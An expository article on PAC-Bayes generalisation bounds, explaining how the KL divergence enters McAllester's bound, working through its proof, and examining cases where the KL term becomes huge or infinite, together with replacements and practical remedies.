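# KL divergence in PAC-Bayes bounds, and replacements based on Wasserstein distances and integral probability metrics

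## What a PAC-Bayes bound says and how the KL divergence enters it

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory about predictors that involve a random choice, such as a neural network whose weights are drawn from a probability distribution. They limit how much worse such a predictor will do on new data than on its training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's phrase for a guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to the two distributions over predictors that the theorems compare, called the prior and the posterior. The prior must be fixed before the data arrive, and the learner chooses the posterior afterwards. The further the posterior is from the prior, the weaker the guarantee. Nearly all of these theorems measure this difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information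 theory.

*Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit, Moran and colleagues, 2022) and *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Beck, Ochs and Fadili, 2026) replace the KL divergence in the classical theorem with other distances. Whether this replacement is worthwhile depends on what the KL divergence does in the theorem, which is easiest to see by building up to the theorem from simpler bounds.

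### One predictor, then many

Suppose a learner has n training examples drawn independently from the same unknown source. A hypothesis h is a predictor, for example one setting of all the weights in a network, and H is the set of all hypotheses the learner could end up with. A loss function scores h on each example with a number between 0 and 1; for a classifier the usual score is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. The risk L(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from the source, which for a classifier is its error rate on new data. The learner can't compute the risk because the source is unknown, but it can compute the empirical risk L̂(h), the average loss on the n training examples. The generalisation gap is Δ(h) = L(h) − L̂(h).

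If someone picks h before looking at the examples, the gap is easy to control. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, implies that Δ(h) reaches ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Call the failure probability one is willing to accept δ, set it equal to that expression and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ(h) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

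For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.012. So with 95% confidence, a classifier that gets 3% of the examples wrong has a true error rate below 4.3%.

The argument fails for a trained predictor because the learner chose h for its low loss on these same examples. Among millions of hypotheses, some will have a much lower loss on the sample than in expectation, and minimising the training loss tends to select them.

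The crudest fix is to allow for every hypothesis the learner might have chosen. If each of M hypotheses has a failure probability of at most δ/M, the total is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ all of them satisfy Δ(h) ≤ √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). For a hundred hypotheses this is still only 0.019, but for neural networks it is too large to be useful. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) illustrates this with a small network that has 10,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units, and 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks, and with n = 10,000 the formula gives about 5.9. (The paper prints 13.58, which does not match the expression beside it.) An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it gives no information. Even a million examples would only reduce it to 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate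 of random guessing on a two-class problem.

Dividing δ equally is wasteful if some hypotheses looked more promising than others from the start. One can divide it unequally, giving h the share δP(h), where P is any probability distribution over the hypotheses that does not depend on the data. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, starts from the bound that results, which again holds for all h at once:

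Δ(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Like a prior in Bayesian statistics, the prior P can encode domain knowledge. Unlike in Bayesian statistics, the guarantee holds even if that knowledge is wrong, although a poor prior makes the bound loose. The prior cannot favour every hypothesis because its probabilities must sum to 1, and the larger the set of hypotheses, the less probability it can give each one on average.

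This works as long as one can list the hypotheses. Real-valued weights cannot be listed, and a continuous prior gives each setting of them probability zero, so ln(1/P(h)) is infinite for every h. PAC-Bayes theory avoids this problem by dropping guarantees for single hypotheses.

### Randomised predictors and the KL divergence

A randomised predictor is a probability distribution Q over H. For each new input, one draws a fresh h from Q and returns the answer that h gives. L(Q), L̂(Q) and Δ(Q) are the averages of L(h), L̂(h) and Δ(h) over these draws. Q is called the posterior, but the learner may choose it in any way after seeing the data, not only by Bayes' rule. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes such distributions in PAC-Bayes work as arising from optimising the bound. The learning algorithm need not use the prior, which may exist only for the analysis, a point that *An Information-Theoretic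 Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) takes from the learning theorist Omar Rivasplata. An ordinary deterministic network corresponds to a Q with all its mass on one h, known as a Dirac distribution.

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, over draws from Q, of the logarithm of Q's density relative to P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln(dQ/dP) ].

Here E_Q is the average over h drawn from Q, and dQ/dP is roughly the ratio of the probability Q puts around h to the probability P puts there. If the set of hypotheses is countable, the formula becomes the sum over h of Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)). All logarithms are natural.

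The divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q and P are the same distribution. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if Q puts mass anywhere that P puts none. It is also not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance. For example, if the prior P gives two hypotheses probability 0.5 each and the posterior Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(Q‖P) is 0.37 and KL(P‖Q) is 0.51.

Suppose Q is the prior P restricted to a set of hypotheses with prior probability p. On that set Q is 1/p times as dense as P, so KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p). A KL divergence of 1,000 therefore means restricting the prior to a fraction e^(−1000) of its mass. In a large network, even this restriction can leave most of the weights undetermined. For example, suppose the network with ±1 weights has a million of them, and each is an independent fair coin flip under the prior. A posterior that fixes k of the weights and keeps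 the others random has a KL divergence of k ln 2, which reaches 1,000 when 1,443 weights are fixed.

### McAllester's bound

Let P be any distribution over H that does not depend on the training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, every distribution Q over H satisfies

Δ(Q) ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) ).

Amit et al. and Beck et al. both start from this version. Notation varies between papers (McAllester uses m for the number of examples, and Alquier uses ρ and π for the posterior and the prior), but the content is the same.

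Most importantly, the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so the learner can choose any Q after seeing the data and the bound still applies. Everything on the right-hand side is known or computable, so adding L̂(Q) to it gives an upper bound on the error rate on new data without a held-out test set.

The table below gives the bound for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, where ln(n/δ) is 12.2. The last column shows how many weights in the ±1 network a posterior with each KL value can fix.

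| KL(Q‖P) | Limit on the gap Δ(Q) | Weights settled, of 1,000,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 0.225 | 1,443 |
| 5,000 | 0.501 | 7,213 |
| 20,000 | 1.000 | 28,854 |

At KL = 0, where the learner ignores the data and keeps the prior, the limit is 0.025. This is about twice the 0.012 for a single hypothesis chosen in advance, because it must hold for all posteriors at once. The bound becomes vacuous near KL = 20,000, whatever the training loss, and the posterior reaches that value before it has fixed 3% of the weights. A posterior that fixes all the weights has a KL divergence of 693,216, and the limit is again 5.9.

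The confidence level has much less effect on the bound than the KL divergence does. Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds less than 4 to the numerator, and at KL = 1,000 the bound remains 0.225 to three decimals. The bound depends mainly on the KL divergence per training example. For the bound to guarantee a gap under 0.1 with 10,000 examples, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior can be at most about 188.

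The bound covers the average over hypotheses drawn from Q. Alquier gives a companion result for a single draw, in which the logarithm of dQ/dP at the drawn h replaces the KL divergence and the probability is over both the data and the draw. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the bound also covers the predictor that averages the outputs of all hypotheses under Q, because the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average loss. This argument does not apply to a classifier's 0-1 loss, which is not convex. A small gap between training error and error on new data does not imply a small error, since a coin-flipping classifier has almost no gap but a high error. As Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) stress in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, low error on new data also requires an inductive bias that suits the problem, and at some point that bias has to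 come from outside the data.

McAllester proved that, for a finite set of hypotheses, the posterior that minimizes the bound is a Gibbs distribution, whose density relative to the prior is proportional to exp(−β L̂(h)) for some β. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with −β L̂(h) in place of the log-likelihood. The best β grows with n and with the KL divergence. In the running example, at KL = 1,000, it is about 9,000, so each additional training mistake makes a hypothesis about 2.5 times less likely under Q.

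McAllester also found that a simpler posterior, the prior restricted to hypotheses whose training loss falls in a narrow band, does nearly as well. Its KL divergence from the prior is the logarithm of one over the prior probability of that band, so the bound depends on how often a random draw from the prior fits the data. If one draw in e^1000 has a training loss of 2%, the restricted prior has a risk of at most 0.02 + 0.225, or about 25%.

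### Where the theory came from

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson started this line of work in 1997 with *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. McAllester followed with *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998). According to the abstract of its 1999 journal version, the theorems were meant to allow an informative prior while still giving a guarantee for every possible source of independent data. McAllester also coined the name, because P resembles a Bayesian prior. The 1998 theorems already apply to any prior on any set of hypotheses, but the bound with KL(Q‖P), which holds for every posterior Q at once, came in McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999). Olivier Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) then developed a family of bounds with a free parameter in place of the square root. Alquier considers many of its techniques still underused.

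The constants have improved a little since 1999, when the numerator was KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 and the denominator was 2n − 1. By 2003 McAllester had reduced the numerator to KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2. With n = 10,000 and KL = 0, the 1999, 2003 and current versions give 0.041, 0.027 and 0.025. At KL = 1,000 they give 0.227, 0.225 and 0.225, so the differences hardly matter for a posterior far from the prior.

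### The proof, step by step

The proof is short, and the KL divergence enters it at one point only. Fix a training set S for the moment. Let Δ₊(h) be the gap where it is positive and zero otherwise, and look at the function

g(h) = 2(n−1) Δ₊(h)².

The learner cares about the average of g under Q. But Q depends on the data in some unknown and possibly complicated way, which makes that average hard to handle directly. The average under P is much easier. To get from one to the other the proof uses the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which holds for any bounded function g and any two distributions:

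E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(g)].

This is the change of measure. Alquier's proof of it takes two lines. Let P_g be the distribution whose density relative to P is exp(g)/E_P[exp(g)], that is, the prior tilted towards hypotheses where g is large. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(Q‖P_g) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[g] + ln E_P[exp(g)],

and since the left-hand side cannot be negative, the inequality follows. It becomes an equality when Q is P_g itself. So the penalty is as small as it can be: anything less than KL(Q‖P) would fail for the function g = ln(dQ/dP).

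For the g above, the inequality reads

2(n−1) E_Q[Δ₊²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z(S), where Z(S) = E_P[ exp(2(n−1)Δ₊²) ].

Z(S) depends on the training set and the prior but not on Q, so any bound on Z(S) applies to all posteriors simultaneously. This is why the theorem holds for every Q.

Now average Z(S) over all the training sets the source might have produced. This is a double average, over h drawn from P and then over S, and the order can be swapped (Fubini's theorem) because P is the same distribution for every S:

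E_S[Z(S)] = E_P[ E_S[ exp(2(n−1)Δ₊(h)²) ] ].

The swap is the step that requires the prior P to be chosen independently of the training examples. Without that requirement, one could train a network until it memorised the examples, concentrate both P and Q on that network, and get KL = 0. The formula would then limit the gap to 0.025, even though the network might be wrong on every new input.

After the swap, h inside the inner average no longer depends on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. The quantity exp(2(n−1)Δ₊²) exceeds a number t > 1 only if Δ₊ exceeds √(ln t / (2(n−1))), which has probability at most t^(−n/(n−1)). Integrating this over t from 1 to infinity gives n − 1, and the interval from 0 to 1 adds at most 1. The inner average is therefore at most n for each h, and so is the average of Z(S). The n inside the logarithm of the final bound comes from this bound. The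 exponent uses 2(n−1) instead of the more natural 2n because with 2n the bound on the probability would be only 1/t, and its integral would diverge.

(Amit and colleagues and Beck and colleagues run the argument with Δ² itself. Strictly, the one-sided Hoeffding inequality they cite handles only the positive part. A two-sided version gives 2n − 1 in place of n, which adds at most ln 2 to the numerator.)

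The last two steps are routine. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most n exceeds n/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, ln Z(S) is at most ln(n/δ), and for every Q

2(n−1) E_Q[Δ₊²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ).

By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so Δ(Q) ≤ E_Q[Δ₊] ≤ √(E_Q[Δ₊²]). Dividing by 2(n−1) and taking the square root finishes the proof.

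### What the change of measure requires of the gap

Very little, as it turns out. The only fact about the gap that the proof uses is that the average of exp(2(n−1)Δ₊²), over the prior and over training sets, is at most n. Statisticians call such a quantity an exponential moment. Hoeffding's inequality supplies it one hypothesis at a time, from nothing more than independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1. (For a loss between 0 and C, divide by C first; the whole square root then grows by a factor of C.)

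The proof never compares the gap at one hypothesis with the gap at another, so Δ can jump between neighbouring settings of the weights. This happens with the 0-1 loss, where a tiny change in a weight can flip a prediction. The loss needs neither a derivative nor a Lipschitz constant (a cap on how fast it changes as the weights move). H may be infinite, and neither its size nor the number of parameters d appears in the formula. However, d can still enter through the KL term, as it did with the ±1 network, where each settled weight added ln 2.

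The exponential moment matters because the plain average of g under the prior gives too weak a bound. If only that average is known, and the posterior Q is P restricted to a set of probability p, the best conclusion is that E_Q[g] is at most E_P[g]/p. With p = e^(−1000), this multiplies the average by e^1000, which makes the bound useless. Knowing that exp(g) has a moderate average under P is much stronger, because it means g can be large only on sets of very small prior probability. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality then adds 1,000 instead of multiplying by e^1000, and 1,000 is small compared with the 2(n−1) = 19,998 of the running example.

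Q can put mass only where P does, since otherwise the KL term is infinite. Amit and colleagues and Beck and colleagues remove this restriction by replacing the Donsker-Varadhan inequality with a different change of measure. They keep the swap of averages and the Hoeffding, Markov and Jensen steps, but they also need to control how much Δ² can differ between hypotheses, which the KL proof does not require.

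## When the KL term becomes huge or infinite

A KL-based bound gives no information when the KL term is infinite or too large for the number of examples. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 20,000. The KL divergence between distributions over the weights of a neural network easily exceeds this.

### Posterior mass where the prior has none

The KL divergence is finite only if the posterior Q puts no mass where the prior P puts none, a condition called absolute continuity. Suppose the prior draws each of a million weights uniformly between −1 and 1. If the posterior lets just one weight exceed 1 once in a billion draws, the KL divergence is infinite. The prior therefore limits in advance where the posterior can put mass. Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024) contrast this drawback with the Wasserstein distance in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*.

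The KL divergence is infinite if the posterior puts any mass on a set with zero prior probability, but it can stay moderate if the prior probability is only tiny. If the posterior puts 1% of its mass on a set with prior probability e^(−1000), that set adds only about 10 to the KL divergence. Beck and colleagues write that a prior concentrated on poor hypotheses keeps the posterior from concentrating on good ones. Strictly, this is true only if the good ones have prior probability zero. If their prior probability is p > 0, the posterior can concentrate on them with a KL divergence as small as ln(1/p).

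A learner who worries about a mismatch between prior and posterior can guard against it beforehand by mixing 1% of a broad distribution R into the prior. The mixture's density is at least a hundredth of R's everywhere, so the KL divergence of Q from the mixture is at most KL(Q‖R) + ln 100, where ln 100 is about 4.6. The KL term is then finite whenever KL(Q‖R) is, though it may still be enormous.

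An ordinary deterministic network with real-valued weights has a Dirac posterior, so its KL divergence from every continuous prior is infinite. To make the divergence finite, the learner would need to choose a prior before training that puts a point mass on the exact weights that training will find. If the prior is a Dirac distribution, the KL divergence is 0 when it coincides with the posterior and infinite otherwise.

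In practice the learner therefore adds noise, usually by centring a Gaussian on the trained weights. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) point out in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* that the bound then applies to the noisy network, which makes mistakes on the training examples even if the original network makes none.

On a real computer the KL term is finite, because the weights have only finitely many possible settings. With a uniform prior over all bit patterns of a million 32-bit weights, the KL divergence for any single network is 32 × 1,000,000 × ln 2, or about 22 million. The bound on the gap is then 33, which is still too large to be useful.

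No proof can remove the infinity without further assumptions. Suppose that, for every training set, H contains a network that has memorised the examples and is wrong on every other input. The gap of that network is close to 1, and a continuous prior gives it probability zero. A theorem that holds for every posterior, and assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss, must also hold for a Dirac posterior on that network. A useful bound for deterministic networks must therefore assume more about H or about how the gap varies across it.

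### Gaussian posteriors: a shifted mean and a changed width

Most PAC-Bayes work on neural networks uses Gaussian distributions, which have mass everywhere and so never violate absolute continuity with each other. Let P and Q be Gaussians over d weights with means μ_P and μ_Q, and let every weight vary independently with standard deviation σ_P under P and σ_Q under Q. The logarithm of the density ratio at h is

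ln(dQ/dP) = d ln(σ_P/σ_Q) + ‖h − μ_P‖²/(2σ_P²) − ‖h − μ_Q‖²/(2σ_Q²),

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. For h drawn from Q, the average squared distance to μ_Q is dσ_Q², and the average squared distance to μ_P is dσ_Q² + ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖². Substituting these gives

KL(Q‖P) = ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖²/(2σ_P²) + d [ ln(σ_P/σ_Q) + σ_Q²/(2σ_P²) − 1/2 ].

The bracket is zero when the widths are equal and positive otherwise.

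With equal widths σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². The table shows how a distance of 1 affects the bound when n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Width σ of both distributions | KL(Q‖P) | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 5.0 |

The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 1 in every row. The number of weights matters here only through the total length of the shift. For example, a million weights that each move by 0.001 also produce a shift of length 1.

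Training usually also has to narrow the distribution, because a network that fits the data tolerates only a limited amount of noise in its weights. If σ_P = 0.1 and σ_Q = 0.01, each weight contributes ln 10 + 0.005 − 0.5, or 1.81. For a million weights, the KL divergence is about 1.8 million even if the mean has not moved, and with 10,000 examples the limit on the gap is 9.5. Narrowing about 11,000 of the million weights tenfold already makes the bound vacuous, and keeping the limit below 0.1 allows narrowing only about 100. When the posterior is already narrow, halving its width again adds about ln 2 per weight, the same as fixing a ±1 weight. As the width goes to zero, the posterior approaches a Dirac distribution and its KL divergence goes to infinity, though only logarithmically.

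The KL term is much larger when the posterior is wider than the prior. If the widths are reversed, with σ_P = 0.01 and σ_Q = 0.1, each weight contributes 50 − 0.5 − 2.3 = 47.2, which is 26 times as much as before, and 424 such weights are enough to make the bound vacuous. The log density of a Gaussian falls with the square of the distance from its mean, so a typical draw from the posterior lands where the prior has almost no probability. The KL divergence can even be infinite if the posterior has heavier tails. For example, the Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that the average squared weight is infinite. If the posterior of one weight is Cauchy, its KL divergence from any Gaussian prior is infinite, although both distributions have positive density everywhere. Absolute continuity is thus not sufficient for a finite KL divergence, though it is necessary.

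The learner has to choose σ_P before seeing the data. A larger σ_P reduces the shift term but, once σ_P exceeds σ_Q, increases the width term. The next table varies only σ_P, for a posterior with a million weights, σ_Q = 0.01 and a shift of length 1.

| Prior width σ_P | Cost of the shift | Cost of the width | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 1,807,585 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
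| 0.001 | 500,000 | 47,197,415 | 49 |

A tenfold change in either direction makes a weak bound useless. Sucker and colleagues observe that if a learner trains by minimising the bound, a KL term this large can dominate the training loss and keep the posterior close to the prior. The usual remedy is to learn the prior from part of the data.

### Infinite, vacuous or unstable

Critics of the KL divergence often treat these problems as one, but they have different remedies. When the KL term is infinite, more data never helps, so the learner has to change the prior or add noise to the posterior. When the term is finite but the bound is vacuous, more data tightens the bound. With a hundred million examples, the KL divergence of 1.8 million above would limit the gap to 0.095.

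A separate criticism, made by Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues (2023) in *Learning via Wasserstein-Based High Probability Generalisation Bounds*, is that the KL divergence can behave erratically because it ignores the geometry of the underlying space. Their evidence comes from generative modelling, where the KL divergence compares distributions over data such as images. In a PAC-Bayes bound it compares distributions over hypotheses, so the evidence applies only by analogy. For Gaussians of fixed width, the KL divergence has an exact formula that is smooth rather than erratic, although it can be steep. At σ = 0.001, increasing the distance between the means from 1 to 1.01 adds about 10,000 to the KL divergence, about half the value at which a bound based on 10,000 examples becomes vacuous.

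The KL divergence is unstable in two situations. The first is near Dirac distributions, where it jumps from 0 to infinity as soon as the two points separate. The second is when the learner has no formula for it and estimates it by averaging the log density ratio over random draws from the posterior. For example, if the posterior puts 0.1% of its mass where the log ratio is a million, that region adds 1,000 to the KL divergence, but a sample of 100 draws misses it about nine times out of ten. The estimate is then far too low, and a bound computed from it is not guaranteed to hold.

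### Training runs whose limits are fractals

The learner can keep the KL divergence finite by choosing the noise. But one might instead want a bound for the distribution that training produces through its random choices. *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2021) shows that this distribution can converge to one with no density.

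Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly picks a random batch of examples and moves the weights a step of size η down the gradient of the loss on that batch. There are finitely many batches, so each step applies one of finitely many maps to the weights. If these maps bring points closer together on average, the distribution of the weights converges to the same limit wherever training starts.

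The simplest example has a single weight w and two training examples, with losses w²/2 and w²/2 − w. Each step picks one of the two at random and replaces w by (1 − η)w or by (1 − η)w + η. With η = 2/3, these maps shrink the interval from 0 to 1 onto its left third or its right third. Repeating this removes the middle third of every remaining interval and leaves the Cantor set, a fractal of total length zero and dimension 0.63. Every prior with a density gives the Cantor set probability zero, so the KL divergence between the limiting distribution of w and any such prior is infinite. With η = 1/100 or 1/3, the two images overlap, and the limiting distribution is spread over the whole interval.

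Viallard and colleagues argue that the learner cannot build the fractal into the prior because the fractal depends on the training data. Linear regression with d weights, n < d training examples and a penalty λ‖w‖²/2 is an example. Each training step with learning rate η multiplies the part of w perpendicular to all the training inputs by 1 − ηλ. That part shrinks to zero, so the limit lies in the n-dimensional subspace that the inputs span. For inputs in general position and d ≥ 2n, the subspaces of two independent training sets meet only at the origin. A probability distribution can give positive mass to only countably many sets that do not overlap, so a single prior gives zero probability to the limits for almost all training sets.

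That argument works only when there is a continuum of possible training sets. If the data come in finite precision, there are only finitely many, and the average of the limits over all of them, weighted by their probabilities, is a valid prior. The KL divergence from this prior is at most the logarithm of one over the probability of the training set, which is typically about n times the entropy of one example. A bound based on that figure is finite, but it is vacuous once the entropy exceeds 2 nats (about 3 bits), as it does for almost any real data.

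A real training run stops after finitely many steps. If the starting weights are fixed, SGD can reach only finitely many outcomes in that time, so its distribution is singular (concentrated on a set of zero volume) at any step size, even without a fractal. Starting weights are nearly Gaussian in practice before the random seed is set. If they are Gaussian in the Cantor example, w after k steps is a mixture of 2^k Gaussians of width 3^(−k). This mixture has a density, and its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior grows by about 0.41 per step, becoming infinite only in the limit. After 34 steps the KL divergence is about 14, and the width is already below the resolution of double-precision arithmetic.

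For regularised linear regression with batches of size b, Camuto and colleagues prove that the limiting distribution has dimension at most log(n/b) / log(1/(1 − ηλ)). With n = 10,000, b = 100, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, this bound is about 46,000, so the limit is singular for a model with a million weights, but the bound doesn't show whether it is singular for a model with a thousand. Training on larger problems may also never get near the limit. With the same settings, the part of the weights that should die out shrinks only by a factor of e in 10,000 steps, which is 100 passes through the data.

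The result for neural networks covers one hidden layer with smooth units, and it requires a penalty λ larger than a constant that depends on the sizes of the inputs, the errors and the output weights. Practitioners usually set λ far too small to guarantee this, and they reduce the step size during training instead of keeping it constant. The paper's experiments on larger networks show that a complexity measure from its theory correlates with the generalisation gap, but they do not test whether the trained weights have a singular distribution. Camuto and colleagues say the main limitation is that their results are asymptotic.

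Their bound on the generalisation gap is of order √(dimension/n), up to logarithms, so a limit with a low fractal dimension generalises well. But such a limit is singular, so its KL divergence from a continuous prior is infinite.

### An easy class that defeats the bound

Each of these examples concerns a particular posterior, so a better algorithm or prior might avoid the problem. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, Livni and Moran (2020) prove that no choice of algorithm and prior can avoid it for one very simple task.

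The task is to learn an unknown threshold k, where a whole number x has label −1 if x is at most k and +1 otherwise. The learner picks any threshold consistent with the n examples. The error is the probability that an input falls between the chosen threshold and k. If the error exceeds ε, then no example fell in a region of probability at least ε next to k. This happens with probability at most 2e^(−nε), counting both sides of k, so 22 examples suffice for an error below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however many possible inputs there are.

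Livni and Moran prove the following. Fix the number of examples n, and take any algorithm that turns n examples into a posterior, which need not be a distribution over thresholds. Then for every number K, however large, there is a source of examples labelled by a true threshold such that, for every prior, at least one training set in 16 leads to

KL(Q‖P) > K or L(Q) > 1/4.

The source depends on the algorithm, but the prior may be chosen with knowledge of the source, which a learner never has. If an algorithm learns thresholds to error 1/4 with 99% confidence, then L(Q) > 1/4 on at most 1% of training sets. Its KL divergence therefore exceeds K on more than 5% of training sets, and its bound is vacuous on those sets.

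No single source is hard for every algorithm, so the proof has to fix the algorithm first and then find a source that is bad for it. If the learner knew how the inputs were distributed, it could pick about 20 thresholds, spaced evenly by probability, so that one of them is always close to the true one. With a uniform prior over these 20, the KL divergence is at most ln 20, or about 3.

A simple case is an algorithm that puts its threshold at the largest example labelled −1. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the numbers from 1 to N, with the true threshold in the middle. The largest negative example then typically falls within roughly N/n numbers of the true threshold. The prior can't depend on the sample, and it can't give high probability to more than a few of these numbers, so the KL divergence is typically about ln(N/n), which grows without limit as N increases for fixed n.

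For arbitrary algorithms, Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the study of regular patterns that appear in any sufficiently large structure. They show that every algorithm has a large set of inputs on which the labels and order of the points almost exactly determine its output. They then draw the inputs uniformly from that set, again with the true threshold in the middle.

A learning algorithm must predict −1 for most points below the middle and +1 for most points above, so its probability of predicting +1 has to jump by at least about 1/n at one of the examples. Because only the order of the points matters, moving that example between its neighbours moves the jump too. Repeated draws from the posterior would therefore locate the example among all the positions I it could have taken. A prior chosen without knowing the position has to spread its mass over all of them. Livni and Moran use this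 to prove a lower bound on the KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the size of I.

The KL bound fails on such an easy class because the KL divergence, unlike the error, does not depend on how many inputs lie between two thresholds. Two thresholds with hardly any inputs between them have nearly the same error, so the learner needs to find the true one only roughly. But the KL divergence is as large for these two as for any other pair, so the bound includes a penalty for specifying the exact threshold.

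### Replies to the theorem

The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* records two objections from reviewers. The first was that the paper's bound is far from the tightest available. Livni and Moran answered that Matthias Seeger's sharper bound can also fail. In general, any bound that becomes vacuous when KL(Q‖P)/n is large enough fails here, because the KL divergence has no upper limit. The second objection was that a one-dimensional problem is of little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that the result holds for every class that contains the one-dimensional classifiers, so it also covers linear classifiers in any dimension.

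The size of the domain, N, is a more serious limitation, which the paper calls perhaps its biggest caveat. The lower bound involves the logarithm of N taken n times over. For 22 examples, N would have to be a tower of exponentials more than 20 levels high before the theorem implied anything. Computer inputs have far smaller domains. For 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all 2^64 thresholds and a Dirac posterior give a KL divergence of 44.4, and McAllester's bound limits the generalization gap to 0.053 for n = 10,000. The same crude method gives a non-vacuous bound until N is about 10^8,680. The theorem rules out a guarantee independent of N, which the classical theory provides, but a KL bound for thresholds works well on real hardware.

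Grünwald and colleagues avoid the theorem by changing what the prior may depend on. They pair each of the n training examples with an example from an imagined second "ghost" sample. The prior may depend on all the pairs but not on which member of each pair was used for training. Thresholds can label the 2n points in at most 2n + 1 ways, so a uniform prior over these labellings gives a KL divergence of at most ln(2n + 1), or 9.9 for n = 10,000, even for a deterministic predictor. More generally, the KL term is at most about D ln(2n) for a class of VC dimension D, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The result restores the classical rate of convergence, but its constants are large. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the confidence term alone exceeds 5, so the bound is not usable at this sample size.

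A simpler way to avoid a huge or infinite KL term is to fit a threshold on half the examples and use it as both prior and posterior for the other half. The KL divergence is then zero, and the bound becomes an ordinary held-out test bound. The bounds of Amit and colleagues also cover linear classifiers, because these classifiers satisfy uniform convergence.

The limitation extends beyond thresholds. Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, collect results that determine exactly which classes of two-valued functions are affected. They call an algorithm KL-stable if, with probability tending to 1, its KL divergence from some prior grows more slowly than n, so that the bound on the gap goes to zero. If the prior may depend on the source, a class has a KL-stable learner exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary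 can force on the best possible learner that predicts labels one at a time and sees the right answer after each. For thresholds it is about log₂ N on N points and infinite on an infinite domain, since the adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the remaining range and declaring the answer wrong.

If the same prior must be used for all sources, a class has a KL-stable learner exactly when it can be learned under pure differential privacy, which strictly limits how much the output may reveal about any one example. One such class is linear classifiers whose examples all lie at least a fixed distance from the boundary. The equivalence guarantees only that some learner for the class is KL-stable, so a particular algorithm may not be.

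Gradient descent has a similar problem even on some convex losses. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) gives a lower bound on the classical PAC-Bayes bound in such a setting. It uses the posterior averaged over all training sets as the prior, which gives the smallest KL divergence on average.

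## How KL bounds are kept useful in practice

The KL term can be smaller than in the examples above. Since 2017 researchers have computed KL-based bounds for trained neural networks that are well below the error rate of guessing, and the best are within a few percentage points of the test error. Researchers call such a bound a risk certificate. To obtain these bounds, they adjusted the posterior's noise, learned the prior from data or compressed the network. They also used a sharper form of McAllester's bound.

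### A sharper bound for small errors

For two probabilities q and p, let

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)),

which is the KL divergence between two biased coins. John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved in 2001, and Andreas Maurer tightened in 2004, a theorem under the same conditions as McAllester's. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ K, where K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

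The certificate is the largest error rate p for which kl(L̂(Q)‖p) is at most K, and a computer finds it numerically. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derived a simple upper limit on it:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + K + √(2 L̂(Q) K).

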